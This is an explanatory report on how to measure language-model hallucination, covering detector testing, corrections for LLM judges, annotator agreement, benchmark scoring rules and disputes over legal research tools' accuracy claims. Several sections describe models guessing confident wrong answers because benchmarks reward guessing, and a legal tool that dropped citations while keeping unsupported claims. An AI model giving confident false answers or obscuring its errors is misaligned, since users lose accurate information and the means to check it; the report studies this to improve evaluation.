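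Testing a hallucination detector takes more responses when the model generating them is more accurate. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 4.4% of GPT-4's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's. At those rates, finding 2,995 hallucinated responses would take about 68,000 responses from GPT-4 but only about 5,800 from Llama. A test on Llama's responses could therefore be smaller, but the result would apply only to the kinds of errors Llama makes.

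Soundness is easier to test, because the tester can sample what the system releases and doesn't have to collect hallucinations first. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of released claims are false, it is enough to check 299 claims and find no errors. In the report's first example, 0.58% of the claims the filter released were false, so it would pass that test only about one time in six. With a sample of 3,000 claims, the test can allow up to 20 errors at the same level of confidence, and the filter would pass about three times in four.

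### What a judge's mistakes do to the measured rate

Few companies can pay people to label 150,000 outputs, so many use a language model as the judge. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs (2%) are hallucinated. The judge correctly flags 180 of them (90%) and wrongly flags 294 of the 9,800 true outputs (3%). The measured rate is then 474 in 10,000, or 4.74%, and 62% of the flags are wrong.

If r is the judge's catch rate, f its false alarm rate and θ the true hallucination rate, then

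measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example this is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0174/0.87, which recovers the 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

When hallucinations are rare, the calculated hallucination rate depends mostly on the false alarm rate, f. Assuming that f is 2% gives a hallucination rate of 3.1%, while assuming 4% gives 0.9%. An error of one percentage point in the catch rate would hardly change the result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates how often users see content that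 breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the LLM judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. Pinterest therefore writes the judge's instructions to minimize false alarms, as long as the catch rate stays high enough.

Small samples of human labels rarely give a precise estimate of f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a check against labelled pairs, the model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) similar. That result is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 9%. If the judge in the hallucination example had been tested only with that check, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 4%. The paper includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, and a report that corrects for the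 judge's errors should do the same.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty, which also shows where human labels help most. In the example, the best split is about 28 labels on true outputs for every one on a hallucination. Even with that split, estimating the 2% with the judge takes about twice as many human labels as labelling a random sample by hand without the judge. If the judge's false alarm rate were 1% instead of 3%, using it would take about 30% fewer labels than labelling by hand.

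Another way to estimate false alarms is to run the check on text that cannot contain the error. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counts citations that match no known publication. Some of these are ordinary typing or matching errors, so the study uses the rate before language models came into use as a baseline and treats only the later excess as hallucinated. A company could similarly run its judge on answers its staff wrote and checked, though the judge may behave differently on text from a model.

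### Reusing the correction for another model

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates change when a different model writes the outputs. Suppose an update makes the chatbot's answers shorter, so the judge now wrongly flags 2% of true outputs instead of 3%. The true hallucination rate is still 2%, but the measured rate falls to 3.76%. If the company still uses f = 3%, the formula gives 0.9%, and the company would wrongly report that it had more than halved hallucinations.

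*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the correction made a comparison worse. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by r − f, which was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, where the judge was close to guessing. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind that made the wrong ranking look certain.

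PPI++ was safer. It starts from a human-labelled sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate, giving them less weight the worse the judge is. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends checking whether r − f differs between the models before applying the same correction to both, but this check is not enough. On mathematics questions, the difference in r − f was within sampling error, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the two models were almost equal.

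New versions of the same system can cause similar problems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested judges on successive versions of software-repair programs. Intervals calculated from the judges' verdicts alone contained the reference difference between versions only 80% of the time, and a majority vote of three judges was still off by 4.3 points on average. Adding judges may not help much, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test.

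### Hallucinations that nobody found

To measure soundness, a tester has to find the errors in a known number of released outputs. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator is the number of all hallucinations that exist, including those that both the detector and the labellers missed.

Labels can miss many errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their sources, and found errors in 128. Across all the summaries studied, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. If a detector had caught every error on the old list and none of the new ones, its measured recall would have fallen from 100% to 76%.

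RAGTruth's labels changed even more when its responses were re-annotated. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that a re-annotation of 408 responses raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865, though some of the increase may come from dividing the same errors into shorter passages. Their own re-annotation of a larger set found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels. Missing labels also distort the false alarm rate, because a correctly flagged hallucination counts as a false alarm if it was never labelled.

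The new lists may be incomplete too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model propose errors, which people then accepted or rejected. Any error that the model didn't propose and the people didn't notice is missing from the lists, and a detector built on a similar model would probably miss it as well.

### Planted errors and independent readers

Testers can get a known denominator for recall by planting errors. If a tester changes 300 correct claims into false ones, the detector's recall on those 300 is easy to calculate. But planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports training a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a language model had written the hallucinations on request. The same approach reached only 66% to 69% on two datasets of natural hallucinations.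 The paper also notes that a model told to hallucinate sometimes writes something true, and that the supposedly clean examples may contain natural errors. Planted errors are therefore more useful for identifying bad detectors than for confirming that a detector is good.

The other way is to estimate the number of undiscovered errors from the overlap between the errors two independent readers find. George Pólya suggested this for proofreading in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Suppose the first reader finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same. The second reader then found a share *c/a* of the first reader's errors. If the second reader also found that share of all the errors, the total is *ab/c*.

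For example, if one reader finds 60 hallucinations, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together the readers found 70, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and software engineers use it to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed.

The estimate is too low if both readers tend to find the same errors. Suppose a text contains 50 obvious hallucinations, of which each reader finds 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%. Each reader finds 50 in total, and about 41 of these are found by both. The formula gives 61, but the text contains 100. Two language models, or a detector and a judge built on similar models, are especially likely to find the same errors.

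False finds raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and only 80% of the items on the other are real, the estimate is 1/0.8, or 1.25 times, the true number. Someone therefore has to check every find before counting. Even then, capture–recapture is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because a high estimate means the labellers probably missed a lot, but a low one may only mean that they missed the same things.

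### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement between annotators can be high by chance when hallucinations are rare. Two people who each flagged 2% of outputs at random would agree on 96% of all outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree on every output.

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the task. The two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), who could compare responses with verified answers and evidence, reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98 across 17 models. Peisakhovsky and colleagues measured 88% raw agreement on the harder task of finding errors in summaries. Two people marked the exact location and type of errors in longer summaries for *Real-World Summarization* (2025), and their marks matched with an F1 of only 0.20, or 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match.

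Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since two people can overlook the same error. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether PhD-level specialists labelled claims in their own fields correctly by hiding claims with known answers among them. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four-fifths of the hidden claims were planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the planted errors. The claims came from long research reports, where checking a single claim can take hours, so labellers would probably do better on a short billing answer.

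Labelling errors limit how strong a recall claim can be, however large the test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are hallucinated, and the labellers find all 20 but also mark 1% of the true outputs as hallucinated. The test then contains roughly 30 "known hallucinations", about ten of which are true. A perfect detector would not flag those ten, so its measured recall would be about 67%. Such labelling mistakes seem common. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-checked 108 errors that people had marked and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct. *LEMON* (2026) found that a language model labelling hallucinations also erred mostly by flagging too much.

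A tester can correct some of this by re-checking every apparent miss. But if the labellers and the detector make the same mistakes, those mistakes won't show up as misses. The same problem affects the correction for a judge's errors. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, error rates estimated from imperfect human labels measure how often the judge agrees with the human, not how often it is right.

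### A test procedure

1. Fix the claim before anyone sees results. This means writing down the reference, what counts as one claim, the recall to be supported and the false alarm rate that is acceptable. The rules should also settle how to label hedged guesses. Kim and colleagues found that existing detectors flag expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, so a test that counts "I'm not sure, but maybe" as a hallucination can overstate how many confident errors a detector catches.

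2. Draw a random sample from actual use. To save labels, the tester can sample suspicious outputs more heavily, as Dobi and colleagues do, provided that every output has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose a detector passed 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them with scores close to its threshold. The tester labels 500 of those and 450 of the other 9,000. Each hallucination in the first group then stands for 2, and each in the second for 20. If the labellers find 15 in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is 50 misses. A single output accounts for 20 of them, so the interval will be wide.

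3. Blind the labellers. At least two people should label each output without seeing the detector's verdict or the name of the system, with some known answers hidden in the batch to measure their own error rates. There is a case for showing them more. The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues reached 90.9% on the hidden claims after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI systems that disagreed with the current labels. But such a review leaves out claims on which the person and the system make the same mistake. A reasonable compromise is to label blind first and then give a third person the disputed cases with all the evidence.

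4. Report both error rates with intervals, along with the answer rate. Suppose the sample contains 5,000 answers, each with one claim, and the system withholds every answer that the detector flags.

   | Quantity | Result | 95% interval |
   |---|---|---|
   | Hallucinations caught | 95 of 100 (95%) | 89% to 98% |
   | True answers flagged | 490 of 4,900 (10%) | 9.2% to 10.9% |
   | Released answers that are false | 5 of 4,415 (0.11%) | 0.04% to 0.26% |
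   | Questions that keep an answer | 4,415 of 5,000 (88%) | 87% to 89% |

The same 5,000 labels give a fairly tight limit on false answers released but leave recall uncertain by nine points, because only 100 of the outputs were hallucinated. If a model did the labelling, the report should also give that model's catch rate and false alarm rate, and the number of human labels used to estimate them.

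5. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the detector, the judge, the documents or the kind of question users ask. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends continuing to audit a random sample between changes, using intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the results. Even a small change in training can matter. When Li and Liu trained Mistral 7B further on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, the share of its summaries with an invented currency amount rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. A fresh sample of 20 summaries would have revealed that change, but a rise from 2% to 3% would take thousands of labels to detect.

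## Reading the scores that benchmarks publish

A company that can't label thousands of its own outputs may rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which others have already tested the leading models. But published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 family of models range from about 1% to 97%. Most of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in what the testers divided the errors by.

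### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. One requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

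Models answer from memory, without search or documents, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

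incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it mainly measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer.

In the original test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply the following results per 1,000 questions.

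| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Published rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 390 | 390 | 220 | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 390 | 494 | 116 | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 160 | 218 | 622 | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Haiku has by far the lowest published rate, but its answers were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5's. The last column and the answer rate matter most for a promise of soundness, because a user sees only the answers the system gives.

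The published rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 400. Its rate is 100 errors out of the 500 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. A new version makes the same 100 errors but correctly answers 300 of the questions that the old one declined. Its rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%.

The current leaders show the same effect. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

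Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The share of its answers that are wrong can't be determined from that figure alone. If the model got 60% of the questions right, about 2.6% of its answers would be wrong, but if it got only 10% right, about 26% would be. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, is third, at 8%. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1%. Such small models can't have memorized many obscure facts, so they probably declined nearly every question, and a program that always answers "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

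The marking rules also affect the score. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this as not attempted, so a hedged guess isn't counted as incorrect. In another example, "1.5" is marked incorrect because the reference answer is "1.5.0".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

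The net score penalizes wrong answers because of an argument Kalai and colleagues made in the 2025 paper that also contains the error bound for base models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. Guessing therefore raises the expected score even when the question is a stranger's birthday and p is 1/365. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to select the ones that guess. Only one of the ten popular evaluations Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for "I don't know".

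They propose a stated confidence target. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to a model that is 80% likely to be right.

| Stated target | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
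|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | abstain |

Kalai and colleagues want this rule in mainstream benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding. They argue that a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beat the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, 24% to 22%. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%, so a penalty of one point for each wrong answer would change their scores to −51 and −4. Nobody had told either model about such a penalty, so these scores don't show how they would behave under it.

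One objection is that a useless system can score well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 on their index, enough to rank fourth if it were added to the 36 models they tested. They suggest reducing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 0.5. But answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one third, so the index would reward many answers that were more likely wrong than right. Publishing the answer rate next to the score seems a better remedy. The problem did not arise in their test, where every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

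People also disagree about how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, since a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer. Stating the confidence target addresses this, because a tester can set several targets and check whether the model becomes more cautious as they rise. AA-Omniscience's instructions discourage wrong answers but don't state the penalty, so a model that answers only when it is 90% sure will lose points for caution that the instructions seem to encourage.

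A harder problem is that the rule suits questions with one short answer better than long documents. A legal memo may contain forty claims, and the writer can leave out the doubtful ones without writing "I don't know." A scoring rule for memos would need to specify a penalty for each omission.

Benchmarks have only partly adopted the proposal. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and the non-hallucination rate at 5%. The other 85% comes from eight other evaluations. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those, it gets 5 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. If it guesses, it gets 6 for accuracy and none for not hallucinating. Guessing therefore lowers its total from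 10 points to 6, although it would raise the score if accuracy were the only measure.

### HalluHard

Models do much worse when they have to write long answers and cite their sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation contains three answers. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

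A system built on GPT-5-mini judges the answers in law, research and medicine. It takes five claims from each answer, searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. The denominator is the number of claims it could extract and check, which is at most 1,500 per subject because the tests used 100 of the opening questions in each.

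In coding, the judge checks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and a single one makes the whole response count as hallucinated. The published average therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with web search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
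| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Newer models have replaced both and may do better. Web search halved Opus's average rate, mostly by improving its answers on research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 in law, and it made Opus slightly worse at coding.

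Search was better at fixing the references than at making the claims match them. On research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A filter that only checked whether the cited works were real would therefore have missed at least three quarters of the remaining hallucinations.

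These rates measure whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A correct statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to recall both the fact and the paper it came from. The score is relevant to a guarantee that every claim matches its cited source, which is a stronger guarantee than many products offer.

It also doesn't measure the answer rate. Fan and colleagues judge the same number of claims from each answer where possible, partly so that models don't gain by writing less. But a model that made five safe claims would still get a lower rate than one that answered the question fully and made a few mistakes. Claims without a citation aren't counted.

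Two postgraduate students checked the judge on a little over 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of the claims, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. If the judge's rate of disagreement held generally and all its disagreements went in one direction, the true figure for Opus with search, reported as 29.5%, could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. An error of that size would not erase the large gap between searching and not searching, but it might erase a difference of a few points between two models.

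Benchmarks that ask single questions can also understate how often models hallucinate in conversations. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise with each turn, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In coding, rates tended to fall, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. A chatbot's refusal to describe a made-up court case is therefore poor evidence of what it will do with a real case that few people have written about.

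### How low and high rates can both be correct

Hallucination rates in the GPT-5 family depend heavily on the task. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of about 1% on LongFact, in which models write at length about well-documented topics. The other figures come from the tests above and from OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic, described at the start of the report. The HalluHard rows are for GPT-5 with thinking. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, reached 96.9% on the research questions. The versions and settings differ somewhat, but too little to explain the range.

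| Test | Task | Hallucination rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | write about well-documented topics | about 1% | claims |
| ChatGPT traffic | answer real users, with browsing | 4.5% | claims |
| HalluHard, coding | write code without search | 41.2% | responses |
| AA-Omniscience | recall difficult facts | 81% | questions not answered correctly |
| HalluHard, research | discuss papers and cite them from memory | 87.3% | claims with citations |

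All five rates can be correct. The second row is the most relevant to how a chatbot will do on ordinary questions, and the last row to generating literature reviews without search.

Benchmark designers also choose hard questions because easy ones no longer separate the models. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed. A trend line joining scores from the two versions would be misleading.

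Older benchmarks become less useful when nobody replaces their questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of that benchmark's own answers may be wrong, so it can measure little further progress by models that use search. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is even older. Both are now useful mainly for understanding earlier papers.

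### Being right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures this on easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Each prompt has a short, definite reference answer, which in this case is 4.

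The main score on Humanity's First Exam is the percentage of families a model passes. A model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the main score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

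Even small error rates should produce a drop of this kind. If a model has a 97% chance of solving each prompt and its errors are independent, it will solve four in a row only 88.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that needs 23 correct steps in a row would fail more than half of its tasks.

This score comes closer than an average does to the strongest kind of guarantee, which a single counterexample refutes. But it doesn't test soundness, because it gives credit only for correct outputs. A system that declined every prompt would pass no families, even though it made no false claims.

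The score also doesn't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so they deliberately collected easy questions that models get wrong. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and a company with a text-only billing assistant learns little from those. Even if a model passed all 136 families, and the families were a random sample of easy tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.2% by the rule of three.

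Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests how consistently chatbots answer questions that matter to the public. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from its 2026 benchmark. Staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, so an answer can lose marks without containing a false claim.

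Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Whether such answers count as errors depends on the date and place that the reference covers. An answer about voter ID might be right in one nation and wrong in another, so a benchmark with a single reference answer could mark it right or wrong.

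Human marking and daily repetition make this benchmark good for finding unstable answers, but much weaker for estimating an error rate. Asking the questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but to only 22 different questions. At 95% confidence, a chatbot that got all 22 right every day could still have an error rate of up to about 13% on other questions of the same kind. This bound assumes that Full Fact drew the questions at random.

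### From a score to a guarantee

All four benchmarks estimate how often a generator makes errors on a selected set of questions. A product has different users, its own documents and often a filter, so its error rate may be higher or lower than the score. If a model answered all 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions without an error, its error rate on similar questions would probably be below 0.05%, but this would put no limit on its error rate when it summarizes a contract or answers the tenth question in a conversation.

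The scores provide even less basis for certifying a detector, because none of these benchmarks measures how many hallucinations a detector catches. An accurate model leaves fewer errors to catch, but the detector could still miss all of them. A trial that Full Fact ran earlier in 2026 came closer to testing detection. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that chatbots made dozens of major errors when they assessed false claims. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many false claims the chatbots assessed and how many of the errors were approvals of those claims.

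HalluHard's judge is a detector, but how often it agrees with people doesn't determine its recall. Suppose 36 of 120 claims are hallucinated and the judge disagrees with people on 15 claims. The judge has caught all 36 hallucinations if the disagreements are all false alarms, but only 21 of them (58%) if they are all misses.

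## Judging a product that is said not to hallucinate

Vendors of legal research tools have made bold promises about hallucination. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database and bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such tools.

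### What the Stanford study measured

The tools search a legal database for documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Magesh and colleagues registered 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that caused errors. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts of a case, and 22 contained a false premise.

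The researchers graded every response by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its sources supported it. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It is "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing. A response counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and correct but ungrounded responses counted as incomplete.

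The last column below is calculated from the others, and the figures for Ask Practical Law AI are approximate.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's rate only because it gave so many incomplete responses. Its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded almost half the time.

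These rates are per response, so a longer answer has more chances to be counted as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had made errors just as often per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, its rate would have been about 26%, so length might explain about half of the gap. The rates are also imprecise. With 202 questions, a measured 17% is compatible with a true rate of 12% to 23%, and a fourth person who regraded 48 responses disagreed with the original grade on 7 of them.

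Access to real documents failed to prevent errors for several reasons. In 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses, the search failed to find the most relevant sources. In 61% of Westlaw's, the model made reasoning errors, often despite having relevant documents. In one response, it attributed a defendant's statement to the court.

### What the vendors objected to

Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product. That version covered Ask Practical Law AI, which answers only from guides by the company's own lawyers, but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had quoted an executive's claim of reducing hallucinations "to nearly zero" without saying that the claim was about the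 untested product. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to AI-Assisted Research. The company then gave them access, and they found that it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two products they tested.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that the study included kinds it rarely or never saw. This could be true, since Magesh and colleagues designed a difficult test and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate on all legal queries. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. Even 90% accuracy would leave one answer in ten inaccurate, which may be acceptable in a research aid but does not fit a claim to avoid hallucinations.

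The company's head of Westlaw product management later said much the same in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), writing that even a 1% error rate would mean that "100% of answers need to be checked". On that view, the tool saves time finding sources, but a lawyer still has to read them.

### A narrow promise that is true

LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and explained that a citation is "linked" if the company could validate it against its database. If it could not, it omits the link to warn the user. The company therefore promises only that every linked citation leads to a real document, which a program can ensure by looking up each citation in a table.

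The promise doesn't cover whether the document supports the sentence that cites it. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool could satisfy the promise by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that a different judge had decided. In another answer, it presented a rule about searching cars as current law and cited the decision that had overruled that rule.

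Filtering citations may make errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the system removed citations to overruled cases but kept the sentences based on them. If so, the reader has no source to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

A broader promise would have to be judged against a more demanding reference. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case. But vendors still advertise the narrower promise. Vaquill, which sells a competing tool, published a comparison listing hallucination rates of about 33% for Westlaw and 17% for Lexis. In the same row, it describes its own product as "Grounded in retrieved opinions;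 cites are clickable".

### Tests since 2024

The Stanford figures are for the tools of early 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the figures predate Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's version of CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a benchmark report from October 2025, covers three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Law firms wrote roughly 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product each came from. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four did better than a group of lawyers working without AI. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. The graders could give partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one response in five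 contained a false statement.

The market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research report, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors tend to withdraw after bad results, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

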